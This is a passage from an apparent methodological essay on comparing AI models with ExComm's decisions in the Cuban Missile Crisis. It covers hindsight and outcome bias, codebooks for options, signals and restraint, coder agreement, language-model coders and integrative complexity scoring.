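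In the transcripts, Blight also found a sense of urgency well before news of the U-2's loss arrived, though many students of the crisis had assumed that the loss created it. Blight pointed to worries about losing the diplomatic initiative and about continuing work at the missile sites. A packet that opened with the pilot's death would wrongly suggest that the shootdown caused the urgency.

#### Nuclear weapons, troops and submarines

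Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, shows that Kennedy and his advisers in ExComm heard a briefing on 26 October about launchers in Cuba for the Luna, a rocket that could carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Many accounts therefore need correcting when they say that ExComm had no idea there were tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons in Cuba. An intelligence report of 27 October, in the documents published by the U.S. State Department (1962), confirmed one launcher but found no positive evidence of nuclear weapons on the island.

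The warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis, later put the number of tactical nuclear weapons at about one hundred. Coleman concludes that American officials assumed without proof that there were warheads. The packet should include the launchers and the lack of evidence, but the assumption only if a record from before the cut-off shows someone making it.

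Participants' memories are a poor substitute for such a record. Decades later McNamara said, "We never in the world believed he had tactical nuclear weapons." George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote that nobody in ExComm had known about the short-range missiles, but the tape of the 26 October briefing contradicts him.

*The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) lists Soviet troops among the things American intelligence missed. The American estimate in October is usually given as about 10,000, and the true total as a little over 40,000. Washington raised its figure after the crisis, so a researcher should take the estimate from a document that had reached ExComm by the afternoon of October 27.

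Four Soviet submarines had also left port on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The U.S. Navy did not know about the torpedoes, as Burr and Blanton (2002) note in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. ExComm did know that American ships were tracking submarines, and had discussed the Navy's plan to signal them with practice depth charges. The tracking and the signaling plan can go in the packet if the date of the discussion is confirmed.

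The best-known submarine incident had not yet happened at 4 p.m., so it can't be part of what Kennedy weighed that afternoon. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, pieced it together from Soviet crew members' accounts. When submarine B-59 surfaced that night, American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannon. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought he was under attack, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him down. Arkhipov's only known public account avoids saying that the torpedo was nuclear, and the crew members who did say so had not witnessed the exchange between the two men.

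The packet can't include Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin either, because it took place late that night. It will also have gaps, because officials still withhold about six lines of the afternoon minutes, including part of what McNamara said about keeping the Soviets from attacking Turkey.

### What knowing the ending does to judgement

Historians who try to leave out later knowledge are working against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The classic experiments are in psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Four other groups each read an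 extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four had a false ending. Everyone then judged how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

In one version, students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who had read of a British victory gave more weight to the detail that British officers learned caution after early defeats.

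Fischhoff then asked 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it. The average effect fell only to 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to predict the answers of students who had not known the ending, which is close to what historians do when they reconstruct a leader's view. Those who had read an ending still inflated its probability, by 8.7 points on average. Neither reduction was statistically significant, so a researcher can't rely on telling historians or coders to forget how a crisis ended.

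Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Hundreds of other papers have dealt with hindsight bias, so the failures are not a good reason to ignore it. But they do suggest that researchers should measure the bias in each new group of coders rather than assume that Fischhoff's figures will apply.

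Knowing an outcome can distort how people rate a decision, as well as how likely they think the outcome was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The odds were the same in both versions, so the result was not evidence of whether the physician had chosen well.

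Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but had still rated the successful decisions higher.

This result has held up in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people and showed each person only one ending. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. It was 0.64 standard deviations even among people who said outcomes should not count.

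Hindsight bias makes the peaceful end of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis look more likely than it did at the time. Outcome bias makes Kennedy's choices look wiser because the crisis ended peacefully, even to a reader who knew the exact odds.

### Where the biases enter

Hindsight can affect a study before anyone has written a packet, because historians tend to choose moments that fit the story they know. Many accounts centre on the supposed naval confrontation of 24 October, but Dobbs found that historians had paid little attention to the American U-2 that strayed over the Soviet Union for ninety minutes on the 27th. It helps to choose decision points by a fixed rule, such as taking every request for a presidential decision on a given day or drawing a random sample from the full list.

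The wording of a packet can also reveal the ending. "Black Saturday" is an obvious example, since the day got that name afterwards. The choice of documents can reveal the ending too, and this is harder to spot. Fischhoff's students changed their view of which facts mattered once they were told an ending, and a historian choosing documents may do the same. A packet consisting of Khrushchev's private offer, the Turkish missiles and Kennedy's doubts about a strike would point to the settlement. The day's papers also included a telegram on President de Gaulle's position and reports that Cuba might accept UN mediation. Leaders had to sort through such material without knowing which parts would matter, and the model should have to as well.

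Outcome bias is most dangerous when coders judge prudence. After gunners fired on planes over Cuba, Kennedy decided to send planes back the next day without escorts. His decision looks patient because no war followed, but it might look reckless if the Soviets had shot down another plane and the crisis had led to war. Coders who know the ending may give Kennedy credit that they would deny a model that proposed the same thing in a simulation that ended badly.

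### Countermeasures and their limits

The most direct protection against hindsight is to use coders who do not know how the crisis ended. Coders who know enough history to understand the documents from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis will almost certainly know its outcome. Finding suitable coders is easier for a less famous crisis, although the records are usually thinner and the leaders may have faced less danger. A good compromise is to use several obscure crises for judging prudence and keep the missile crisis for codes that depend less on judgement, such as whether anyone mentioned a blockade.

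Coders can also finish their work on each decision point before they see the next packet, and learn the outcome only at the end. The researcher should lock the codes for each decision point before releasing the next packet, so that nobody can revise them. A coder can do this only once for each crisis, so a study that later changes its coding scheme will need new coders.

The researcher can check whether a packet leaks the outcome by asking coders to guess it. Suppose 20 coders each choose among four possible outcomes. If they guessed at random, about five would be right on average, and ten or more would be right only about 1.4% of the time. But a high score does not prove a leak, because the facts available at the time may have pointed to the true outcome. Coders should therefore say which passages they based their guess on, so that the second historian can check whether the leaders had that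 information. A low score does not rule out a leak either, since a packet may bias the coders' judgements without enabling them to name the outcome.

Researchers could use Fischhoff's false endings as a stronger test for obscure crises. They could tell one group of coders that the crisis ended peacefully and another that it led to war, then compare the groups' ratings of the same decision. The difference would measure how much the ending affects the coders' judgement. The researchers would have to tell the coders about the deception afterwards, and none of them could work on that crisis again.

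A second historian can help catch a wrong date or a document that arrived late, but both historians know how the crisis ended and may find the same misleading selection of documents natural. A reader unfamiliar with the crisis is more likely to notice when a packet seems to point toward a particular conclusion.

### Replaying a famous crisis

A researcher might try to avoid these problems by having living people replay the 1962 crisis. Participants could receive the same packet as a model, but most would already know that Kennedy chose a blockade and that the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Models usually know this too, and researchers need to test their knowledge separately.

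The consultancy Wikistrat (2022) ran a four-day replay of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which players took the parts of 27 American, Soviet and Cuban decision-makers, wrote 27 policy proposals and voted on them. The organisers asked for proposals that fitted each country's strategy but differed from what its leaders had done. In a second version, described in Wikistrat's *Reliving the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), 24 students and nine of the firm's experts produced 29 proposals in six days. It began with preparatory reading and viewing.

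Wikistrat designed both exercises for teaching. They would be a misleading baseline because the rules steered players away from the historical choices. Without those rules, though, players might have copied Kennedy because they knew his approach had worked. An exercise based on an invented or obscure crisis would be a fairer test, provided the organisers first ask players what they know about the case.

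## Coding options, signals and restraint

Leaders and a model produce very different texts even when they work from the same briefing packet. Kennedy's advisers interrupted one another and left sentences unfinished, while a model usually writes tidy paragraphs. To compare the two, coders need a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling passages of either kind. The codebook in this table is a proposal that nobody has yet tested on the ExComm tapes.

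| | Option | Signal | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A course of action that a speaker describes as open to the government | A statement or visible act meant to tell an adversary what the government will do | Choosing a less forceful course after considering and rejecting a more forceful one that was available |
| Unit coded | Each distinct option, with every speaking turn that mentions it | Each message or act, including messages that leaders considered but did not send | Each decision at a decision point |
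| Rule for hard cases | Two proposals are distinct if the president would have to give different orders to carry them out | An act with another purpose counts only if a speaker mentions its effect on the adversary | If the leader has only postponed the choice, code delay |
| Example | McNamara, 16 October: "we would immediately impose a blockade against offensive weapons entering Cuba" | McNamara, 16 October, drafting an ultimatum: "we will respond directly against the Soviet Union with a full nuclear strike" | Kennedy, 27 October, on striking back the next day: "I think we ought to keep tomorrow clean" |

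### How the options changed on 16 October

Kennedy met his advisers twice on the first day of the crisis. They first discussed air strikes, and by the end of the evening a few of them were working out how a blockade might replace an air strike. The next table lists the main options, based on the JFK Library's text of the morning meeting and Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* for the evening meeting. An option counts as developed if someone adds detail or argues about its drawbacks, and as dropped if the group rejects it or never returns to it.

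| Option | First raised | By whom | What became of it that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike on the missile sites | Morning | Rusk | Developed; Kennedy said, "We're certainly going to do number one" |
| Wider air strike, including airfields and aircraft | Morning | McNamara | Developed; the Joint Chiefs preferred it to a narrow strike |
| Invasion | Morning | Rusk | Developed, mainly as a sequel to air strikes |
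| Rallying allies and warning Khrushchev | Morning | Rusk | Developed; McNamara doubted that it would work |
| Private message to Castro | Morning | Rusk | Developed, then dismissed by Kennedy |
| Blockade after an air strike | Morning | Taylor | Kept as an addition to a strike |
| Blockade without an air strike | Evening | McNamara | Developed, mostly after Kennedy had left |
| Finding a pretext for war | Evening | Robert Kennedy | Dropped; nobody pursued it |
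| Landing paratroopers to seize the missiles | Evening, after Kennedy left | Bundy | Dropped after McNamara objected to the risk |

The blockade has two rows because its purpose changed. In the morning General Taylor wanted ships to keep out new missiles once bombers had destroyed the existing ones. In the evening McNamara proposed a blockade without the bombing, along with constant surveillance of Cuba and a threat to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move. He and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had outlined this and two other courses of action in the 40 minutes before they returned to the White House. A coder can therefore use the tape to establish when the group heard an idea, which may be well after someone thought of it.

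Most of the detail came after Kennedy had left the room, while the recorder was still running. George Ball distinguished between stopping ships altogether and searching them. Bundy pointed out that the Navy might have to shoot at a ship that refused to stop. McNamara conceded that the plan did not seem very acceptable, then added, "But wait until you work on the others." Kennedy heard none of this, so coders should record who was present as well as who spoke.

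On the morning of 19 October, General Taylor told the other chiefs that the White House was moving towards political action plus a blockade, and that Kennedy preferred this (State Department, *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*). A day later, the president's advisers were weighing a limited blockade with an air strike three days later against a limited blockade followed by negotiations (State Department, *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*). These count as two options because they would need different orders. A coder who searched only for "blockade" would think that the group had almost agreed, when its members still differed over whether to bomb.

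Coders should ignore the numbers speakers give to options. In the morning meeting, Kennedy's "third" course was at one point an air strike combined with a blockade, but by the end it was an invasion.

Vice President Lyndon Johnson's remarks are harder to code. That morning he talked of stopping planes, ships and submarines, in a passage so garbled that the transcriber could not make out several words. If he meant a blockade in place of a strike, that option was raised hours earlier than the table shows, and by a different person. But he had just said that, given the choice, he would take the missile base out. The coder should mark the passage as doubtful, check it against the tape, and report the results with and without it.

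Speakers' names can be uncertain too. In the CIA's *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), a transcript of the morning meeting, "Speaker?" marks an unknown voice, and a question mark after a name marks an uncertain identification. Coders should keep those question marks in their data. They also need a complete transcript, because the JFK Library's online text leaves out 18½ of the original 35 pages, including five about which targets to attack.

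A raw count of options favours a model that writes far more than ExComm said, because it has more chances to mention something new. Researchers can plot the number of distinct options against the number of words and see where each curve flattens. They should also report how much the options differ, because ten sizes of air strike are less varied than one air strike and one blockade.

### What leaders said and what they did

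Coders should record public statements, private messages and actions as separate kinds of signal, since a government may say one thing on television and another to an ambassador. They should also include messages that leaders drafted but held back, because discussion of these can show what reaction the leaders expected. The loss of the U-2 over Cuba on 27 October produced an entry of each kind.

| Channel | What happened | Code |
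|---|---|---|
| Public | The Pentagon announced that the United States would meet interference with its surveillance flights with counteraction | Conditional threat of force |
| Private | Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the government would have to answer fire with fire | Threat of force |
| Held back | President Kennedy did not approve a draft message to Khrushchev about the lost plane | Signal considered, not sent |
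| Action | Kennedy planned more flights and postponed any return fire | No force used |

The private message comes from *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (Dobrynin, 1962), and the unsent message comes from the JFK Library's summary of that evening's meeting. The cable records what the Soviet ambassador understood, which may differ from Robert Kennedy's exact words.

The coder measures the gap between signal and action by grading the act the government threatened and the act it carried out on the same scale. Here the threat was firmer than the policy, since the president had not decided to return fire. The right code is "untested" rather than "bluff", because Khrushchev announced his withdrawal the next day, before Kennedy had to choose. Payne avoided the problem of matching signals to actions by having his models output a signal and an action separately on every turn.

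Some acts serve two purposes. When McNamara proposed calling up 24 reserve squadrons that night, he described the call-up as both preparation for an invasion and an indication of what lay ahead. It counts as a signal because he mentioned the second purpose. If nobody had, a coder would have no evidence that ExComm meant Moscow to notice.

Other acts look like signals but did not come from the leaders. Deinema and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Two Faces of American Power*, trace most of the crisis's dangerous incidents to the routines of the two militaries. They also think it helped that each side realised the other's leaders might not have ordered such acts. The codebook therefore needs a field for who authorised each act, so that the U-2 that strayed over the Soviet Far East is not coded as a threat from Kennedy.

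Coders should also record whether speakers discuss how the adversary will interpret a move. In a clear example from the first morning, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon argued that a public warning would push Moscow into promising retaliation, while a quick strike with a short explanation might let it back off. Talk about how allies or voters will react gets a separate code.

A speaker can consider the other side's view and still get the facts wrong. One evening during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy said the Soviet move was as if the United States had suddenly put a large number of missiles in Turkey, which he thought would be very dangerous. "Well, we did, Mr. President," Bundy replied. Kennedy had asked that morning how many weapons America had in Turkey, and someone, probably McNamara, had told him about fifteen. A yes-or-no code would record that Kennedy considered the Soviet side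 but not that he made this error, so coders should also note factual corrections.

### Restraint after the loss of the U-2

Kennedy's response to the loss of the plane is a well-known example of restraint. In the JFK Library's summary of the day, he resists pressure for immediate military action against the anti-aircraft sites. A coder who works from the discussion itself will find a more mixed response and will need four codes to describe it.

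| Code | Test | Example from 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Leaders could have used more force, considered it and decided against it | Kennedy chose not to strike the anti-aircraft site the next morning |
| Delay | Leaders put off the choice and keep the forceful option open | "We will decide tomorrow how we return fire" |
| Inability | Leaders could not have used more force in time | McNamara said it was too late to hit the site that night |
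| Concession | Leaders give the adversary something it has asked for | The secret assurance about the missiles in Turkey |

The line about deciding tomorrow is from the JFK Library's summary of the 4 p.m. meeting. General Taylor read out the news of the pilot's death, then urged an air attack on the site the next day. McNamara wanted to hit it at dawn. For a while Kennedy talked as if he had accepted the reprisal, discussing whether to announce it in advance.

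By the evening meeting Kennedy had changed his mind. He would send reconnaissance planes again on Sunday without attacking anything. If gunners fired on them and Moscow had not sent a satisfactory answer, he expected to destroy all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday. He was holding back on Sunday and putting off a possible strike until Monday, so the codebook should allow one decision to be coded as both restraint and delay. Coding it only as restraint would make Kennedy look more peaceable than he was, and coding it only as delay would ignore the strike he turned down.

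Coders should record the reasons leaders give, not infer their private motives. Kennedy gave several reasons that evening. He thought half-measures against individual guns would do little good, he wanted to hear from Khrushchev first, and he was not yet sure that the site had shot the plane down. He had worried aloud for much of the day about Soviet attacks on Berlin or Turkey, but he did not give that as a reason at this point. Pauly's list of reasons from war games would cover only Kennedy's first reason, under military usefulness. A codebook for real crises should add "waiting for a reply" and "facts uncertain", and let coders choose more than one. Coders should score the quality of each reason separately.

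It can be hard to tell who was pressing for force. History News Network's account of the discussion attributes the remark "They've fired the first shot" to Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, but another published transcript does not name the speaker.

That afternoon the Joint Chiefs had recommended a full air attack and an invasion. Notes of their meeting that evening, published by the U.S. State Department, show that Taylor asked whether they should take out an anti-aircraft site. General LeMay said no, because "We have little to gain and a lot to lose." General Earle Wheeler, the Army chief, agreed and feared that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles. LeMay was turning down a small strike because he wanted a much larger one, although the exchange, read alone, looks like restraint for fear of retaliation. Coders therefore need to compare the option a speaker rejects with the one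 that speaker supports, and code restraint only if the supported option is less forceful.

### Scales for actions

Coders need a scale to decide which of two courses is more forceful. The best known is the escalation ladder that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Its 44 rungs run from "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war", with thresholds between groups of rungs, such as the first use of nuclear weapons. Payne adapted it into a ladder of 30 options that also includes surrender. He showed his models descriptions of the options without numbers, so they had to infer which were more forceful. Human coders could usefully work from unnumbered descriptions too.

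A long escalation ladder makes fine distinctions, but people may dispute the order. Kahn put a "peaceful" worldwide blockade on rung 20, well above large conventional war on rung 12. Most of Kennedy's advisers treated a blockade of Cuba as milder than bombing it, although Ball wondered on the first evening whether a blockade might involve the United States more deeply than an attack. The distances between rungs are also unknown. A move from rung 5 to rung 10 need not be as serious as one from 20 to 25, so an average rung means little. Researchers can ask several specialists to rank the options without telling them who chose each one, then check whether the findings hold under each ranking.

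The Militarized Interstate Disputes data use only five levels: no militarised action, threat of force, display of force, use of force and war. Coders will agree more easily with so few levels, but the scale is too coarse for the main decision of the Cuban missile crisis. It codes a blockade as use of force and would code an air strike that stopped short of war the same way, so Kennedy's choice of the blockade over an air strike would not count as restraint.

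### The ICBe event data

The International Crisis Behavior project offers a more detailed alternative. Its scholars have written narratives of 471 crises between 1918 and 2017, and *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) turns these narratives into a dataset of separate events.

Each coder read a whole narrative and then went through it again sentence by sentence, recording up to three events per sentence. Before choosing a specific label for an event, the coder decided whether it was a thought, speech or an action, who took part, whether it involved armed means, and whether it raised or lowered the level of aggression. One event could contain others, so a coder could record an offer to remove missiles from Cuba in return for the removal of missiles from Turkey. The finished dataset has 18,783 events and 119 kinds of behaviour, including 12 kinds of thought, 13 of speech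 and 94 of action.

Two experts and two undergraduates coded a typical crisis, and another expert settled sentences on which they strongly disagreed. A label stayed in the dataset only if at least one expert had chosen it and it had a majority among either the experts or the undergraduates. Before this screening, when one undergraduate chose a label, an average of 31% of the other undergraduates chose it too, compared with 65% among experts. After the screening, agreement was 73%, partly because the screening had removed labels that few coders chose.

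Agreement between coders was 75% to 80% on broad questions and 50% to 60% on the most specific ones. Some coders applied many labels to a sentence, while others applied only the best match. Coders could also label the same statement as a threat to do something or a promise not to do it. A codebook for deliberations should therefore start with broad questions and include a rule for telling threats from promises.

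Douglass and colleagues used the Cuban missile crisis to test how much of the history ICBe had captured. They gathered 2,020 documents about the crisis and found 51 events that at least five of them mentioned. The project's own narrative contained 17 of these events, and ICBe had nearly all of those 17, more than any competing dataset, although the researchers warn that the samples are too small to distinguish the datasets statistically. ICBe included American threats to attack and the later promise not to invade, while the Militarized Interstate Disputes data reduce the crisis to a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate. Automated systems that scan news reports tend to record too many events. For example, ICEWS recorded 263 detonations of nuclear weapons between 1995 and 2019.

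The test is open to hindsight bias because its list of events comes from later accounts. It is a reasonable check on a history of the crisis, but a weaker check on a record of what leaders were considering at the time.

Event data have a more basic limit for comparisons with AI models, because most of what ExComm discussed never happened. The paratroop landing that Bundy raised never took place, and nobody sent Castro the message that Rusk proposed. Even ICBe, which is unusual in recording thoughts such as fears, wishes, aims and discoveries, has no category for a course that leaders considered and rejected. Researchers cannot code restraint without the rejected options. They can use event data to help grade the actions that governments took, but they must take the options from records of the deliberations.

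### Measuring coder agreement

The agreement figures for ICBe are percentages, which do not correct for chance matches. This matters most when one code is very common. The table gives invented codes for two sets of ten passages, and coders A and B agree on eight passages in each set.

| Passage | Mixed set: A | Mixed set: B | Sparse set: A | Sparse set: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint | None |
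| 2 | Restraint | Restraint | None | Restraint |
| 3 | Restraint | Delay | None | None |
| 4 | Delay | Delay | None | None |
| 5 | Delay | Delay | None | None |
| 6 | Delay | None | None | None |
| 7 to 10 | None | None | None | None |

Percentage agreement is 80% each time. Krippendorff's alpha compares coders' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. The calculation for the mixed set has four steps.

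1. Find the observed disagreement. The coders differ on 2 passages of 10, which is 0.20.
2. Pool all 20 codes. There are 5 for restraint, 6 for delay and 9 for none.
3. Work out how often two codes drawn at random from the pool would match. This is (5 × 4 + 6 × 5 + 9 × 8) ÷ (20 × 19), or 122 ÷ 380, which is 0.32. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.68.
4. Divide observed by expected disagreement and subtract the result from 1. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.68, or 0.71.

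An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the sparse set, the pool has 2 codes for restraint and 18 for none, so random pairs would match 81.1% of the time. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.189 and the observed disagreement is 0.20, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.189, or about −0.06. Each coder found one case of restraint, but in different passages. The 80% agreement came entirely from passages that both coders marked as having no restraint. Most passages in a real transcript contain no restraint either, so a study that reported only percentage agreement could hide an unreliable code.

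Krippendorff usually recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. The mixed set, at 0.71, falls between the two, but ten passages are far too few to rely on. If coder B had also labelled passage 10 differently, as a delay, alpha would have dropped to 0.56. A study needs hundreds of passages and should report a margin of error for each feature.

Alpha also has a version for ranked codes, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This suits an escalation ladder, where confusing a protest with an invasion is a more serious error than confusing neighbouring rungs. With either version, researchers should divide the transcript into passages before coding starts. Otherwise two coders may disagree only because they divided the text differently.

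Coders sometimes disagree because the record is ambiguous. Kennedy often broke off in mid-sentence, and two careful coders may finish his thought differently. Discussing such cases can improve the codebook, but researchers should calculate alpha from the codes assigned before the discussion.

### Language models as coders

People would need a long time to code all of ExComm's talk and even longer to code many runs of a model, so researchers may want a language model to do the coding. Jansen and Pehlke have already used one model to label another's moves in their missile crisis game. But a model coder can make the same mistake thousands of times, so it needs more checking than a human coder.

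The check starts with a sample that two trained people have coded independently. A random sample would contain too few examples of rare features. If restraint occurs in 2% of passages, 200 random passages will contain about four cases, so the researchers should add passages from around known decisions and adjust the results for this. They should use one part of the sample to refine the model's instructions and keep the rest for a single final test, where the model should agree with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other.

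Running the model more than once is worthwhile because codes that change from one run to the next are unreliable. But a second run can't replace a second coder, since two runs may agree because both contain the same error.

A model coder's training data also covers the speakers' reputations, which may affect its codes. It may code an ambiguous remark as restraint because Kennedy made it, but code the same words as aggression if they came from LeMay. Researchers can test for this by swapping the names on a few dozen passages and counting how many codes change. They should also have the model quote the words that support each code, so that a person can check them against the transcript and, where it matters, the tape.

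The most serious danger is that the coder makes different errors on the two kinds of text. Suppose it finds 90% of the cases of restraint in a model's output, where the reasons are spelled out, but only 60% in ExComm's broken speech, and wrongly sees restraint in 5% of the other decisions in both. If it reports restraint in 20% of decisions on each side, ExComm and the model appear equally restrained. The researcher can correct each figure by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. This gives (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05), or 27%, for ExComm and (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 18%, for the model.

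These numbers are invented, but they show how an apparent tie could hide a difference of nine percentage points. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates, so the hand-coded sample must include enough passages from both the tapes and the model's output to estimate the rates for each source separately.

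## Scoring the quality of reasoning and procedure

Codes for options, signals and restraint record what leaders considered and chose, but not how well they reasoned. Since the 1970s, political psychologists have tried to score the quality of reasoning in crisis records. Some measured how complex a leader's thinking was, while others looked for faults in how a group reached its decision. Either approach might supply the separate standard that an evaluator needs to judge both leaders and models.

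### Integrative complexity

Integrative complexity measures how people structure their reasoning, regardless of what they conclude. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate view or aspect of a question, and integration means connecting them, for instance by weighing a trade-off. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes a scoring scale from 1 to 7. A passage gets 1 if it shows neither feature, 3 if it shows only differentiation, 5 if it shows both, and 7 if it also includes a general principle that explains how the connections work and where they stop holding. Scorers use 2, 4 and 6 for passages that only hint at the next level.

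All three invented passages below recommend a blockade.

| Score | Passage | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We must blockade the island. It's the only strong answer, and anyone who wants to wait doesn't understand the Soviets." | One view, with no legitimate alternative |
| 3 | "A blockade would keep out new missiles. On the other hand, it would do nothing about the ones already there. I'd still blockade." | Two considerations, but no connection between them |
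| 5 | "Bombing is the surest way to destroy the missiles, but it leaves Khrushchev the least room to retreat. A blockade gives up some certainty to keep that room, and we can still bomb later." | Two considerations, joined by a trade-off |

Scorers can't simply count phrases. The scoring manual lists "on the other hand" as a hint of differentiation, but a passage containing it can still warrant a 1. New scorers have to reach a correlation of at least 0.85 with an expert, which usually takes a workshop of several days and a lot of practice. Correlation would not reveal a scorer who scored every passage one point too high, so a study should also report coder agreement.

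Researchers usually pick at least five paragraphs at random for each person at each stage of a crisis and average the scores. Five paragraphs are too few to detect small differences. If single-paragraph scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.45. A researcher would need about 32 paragraphs each from a leader and a model for a half-point gap between them to equal two standard errors.

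### Complexity and the outbreak of war

In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. Two, in 1914 and 1950, ended in the First World War and the Korean War. Governments settled the other three peacefully: the Agadir crisis of 1911 (a clash between France and Germany over Morocco), the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962. According to the 2003 account, it also fell before the Korean War and held steady or rose in all three peaceful cases.

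A companion study, *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977), found a similar pattern in the Middle East. It scored UN speeches from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Complexity dropped in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, except in Soviet speeches. *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (Suedfeld and Bluck, 1988) later suggested that a drop in an opposing government's complexity might warn of a surprise attack.

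These results are suggestive, but the first study covered only five crises, however many messages the researchers scored. Even if the two crises that led to war had the two lowest average scores, there would be a one in ten probability of that happening by chance.

Later work also casts doubt on what causes the pattern. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, studied the leaders of three great powers and found that those with low complexity tended to respond to crises in more extreme ways. The link was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for the gravity of the threat and whether violence had triggered the crisis. A leader whose country has just been attacked may both speak more simply and retaliate more forcefully because of the attack. Morrison also found higher complexity when leaders faced a threat of grave damage or a threat to their country's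 existence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger narrows people's thinking.

A president may also simplify a speech to look firm while seeing every side of the question in private. Researchers can check for this by comparing public and private statements from the same period. Suedfeld and colleagues list two studies that found the gap one would expect if leaders were managing impressions, and three that did not.

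One of the two studies that found a gap was *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995). It found that American leaders' reasoning was significantly more complex behind closed doors than in public. A researcher should therefore compare a model's private reasoning with the tapes rather than with Kennedy's television address. Advisers who wanted to bomb and those who wanted to negotiate, the so-called hawks and doves, had similar complexity scores.

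Complexity in Kennedy's inner circle rose as the group weighed solutions, then fell as options closed, though the Kennedy brothers' own scores did not fall. The crisis ended peacefully, so a fall is not a reliable sign of war. Suedfeld and his colleagues write that only the brothers knew of the secret understanding on Turkey, but a few other advisers had helped to settle it on 27 October. If knowing about it made the difference, those advisers' scores should not have fallen either.

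Circumstances can change a score substantially. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee averaged 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 and 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, when his army was much weaker, and his score recovered as soon as he decided to surrender. If a model scored higher than ExComm on 27 October, part of the gap might reflect the advisers' exhaustion, since a model does not get tired over thirteen days.

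#### Complexity is not good judgement

Suedfeld and his colleagues stress that complex thinking is not necessarily better thinking. At Munich in 1938, Hitler, whose reasoning was simple, outmanoeuvred the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, whose reasoning was comparatively complex. Winston Churchill's view of Nazi Germany was simple, and most historians now think he was right. Complex reasoning also takes time and can draw attention to trivial information. One of the chapter's sample passages, a party official's praise for a discussion of "the economic laws of socialism", scores 7 and would score the same if the policy under discussion were disastrous.

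Suedfeld and his colleagues tested the measure and found that scorers who knew the historical background gave similar results to those who did not, so a study could use scorers who don't know how a crisis ended. Official English translations from Russian, German, Hungarian, French and Spanish got about the same scores as the originals. The tests did not cover Arabic, the language of Saddam Hussein's tapes. The Soviet Presidium notes are less suitable, because the method needs connected prose and many of the notes are fragments.

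Scoring by hand is slow, but Suedfeld (2010) found in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* that a faster method was less accurate. The difference was large enough to justify using human scorers when the aim was to predict how a crisis would end.

### Faults in procedure

A group can also be judged by how it decides. The psychologist Irving Janis and a colleague listed seven faults in decision-making, given here in simplified wording with hypothetical examples.

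| Fault | What it might look like in October 1962 |
|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of aims | Nobody asks whether the aim is to remove the missiles or only to keep out more |
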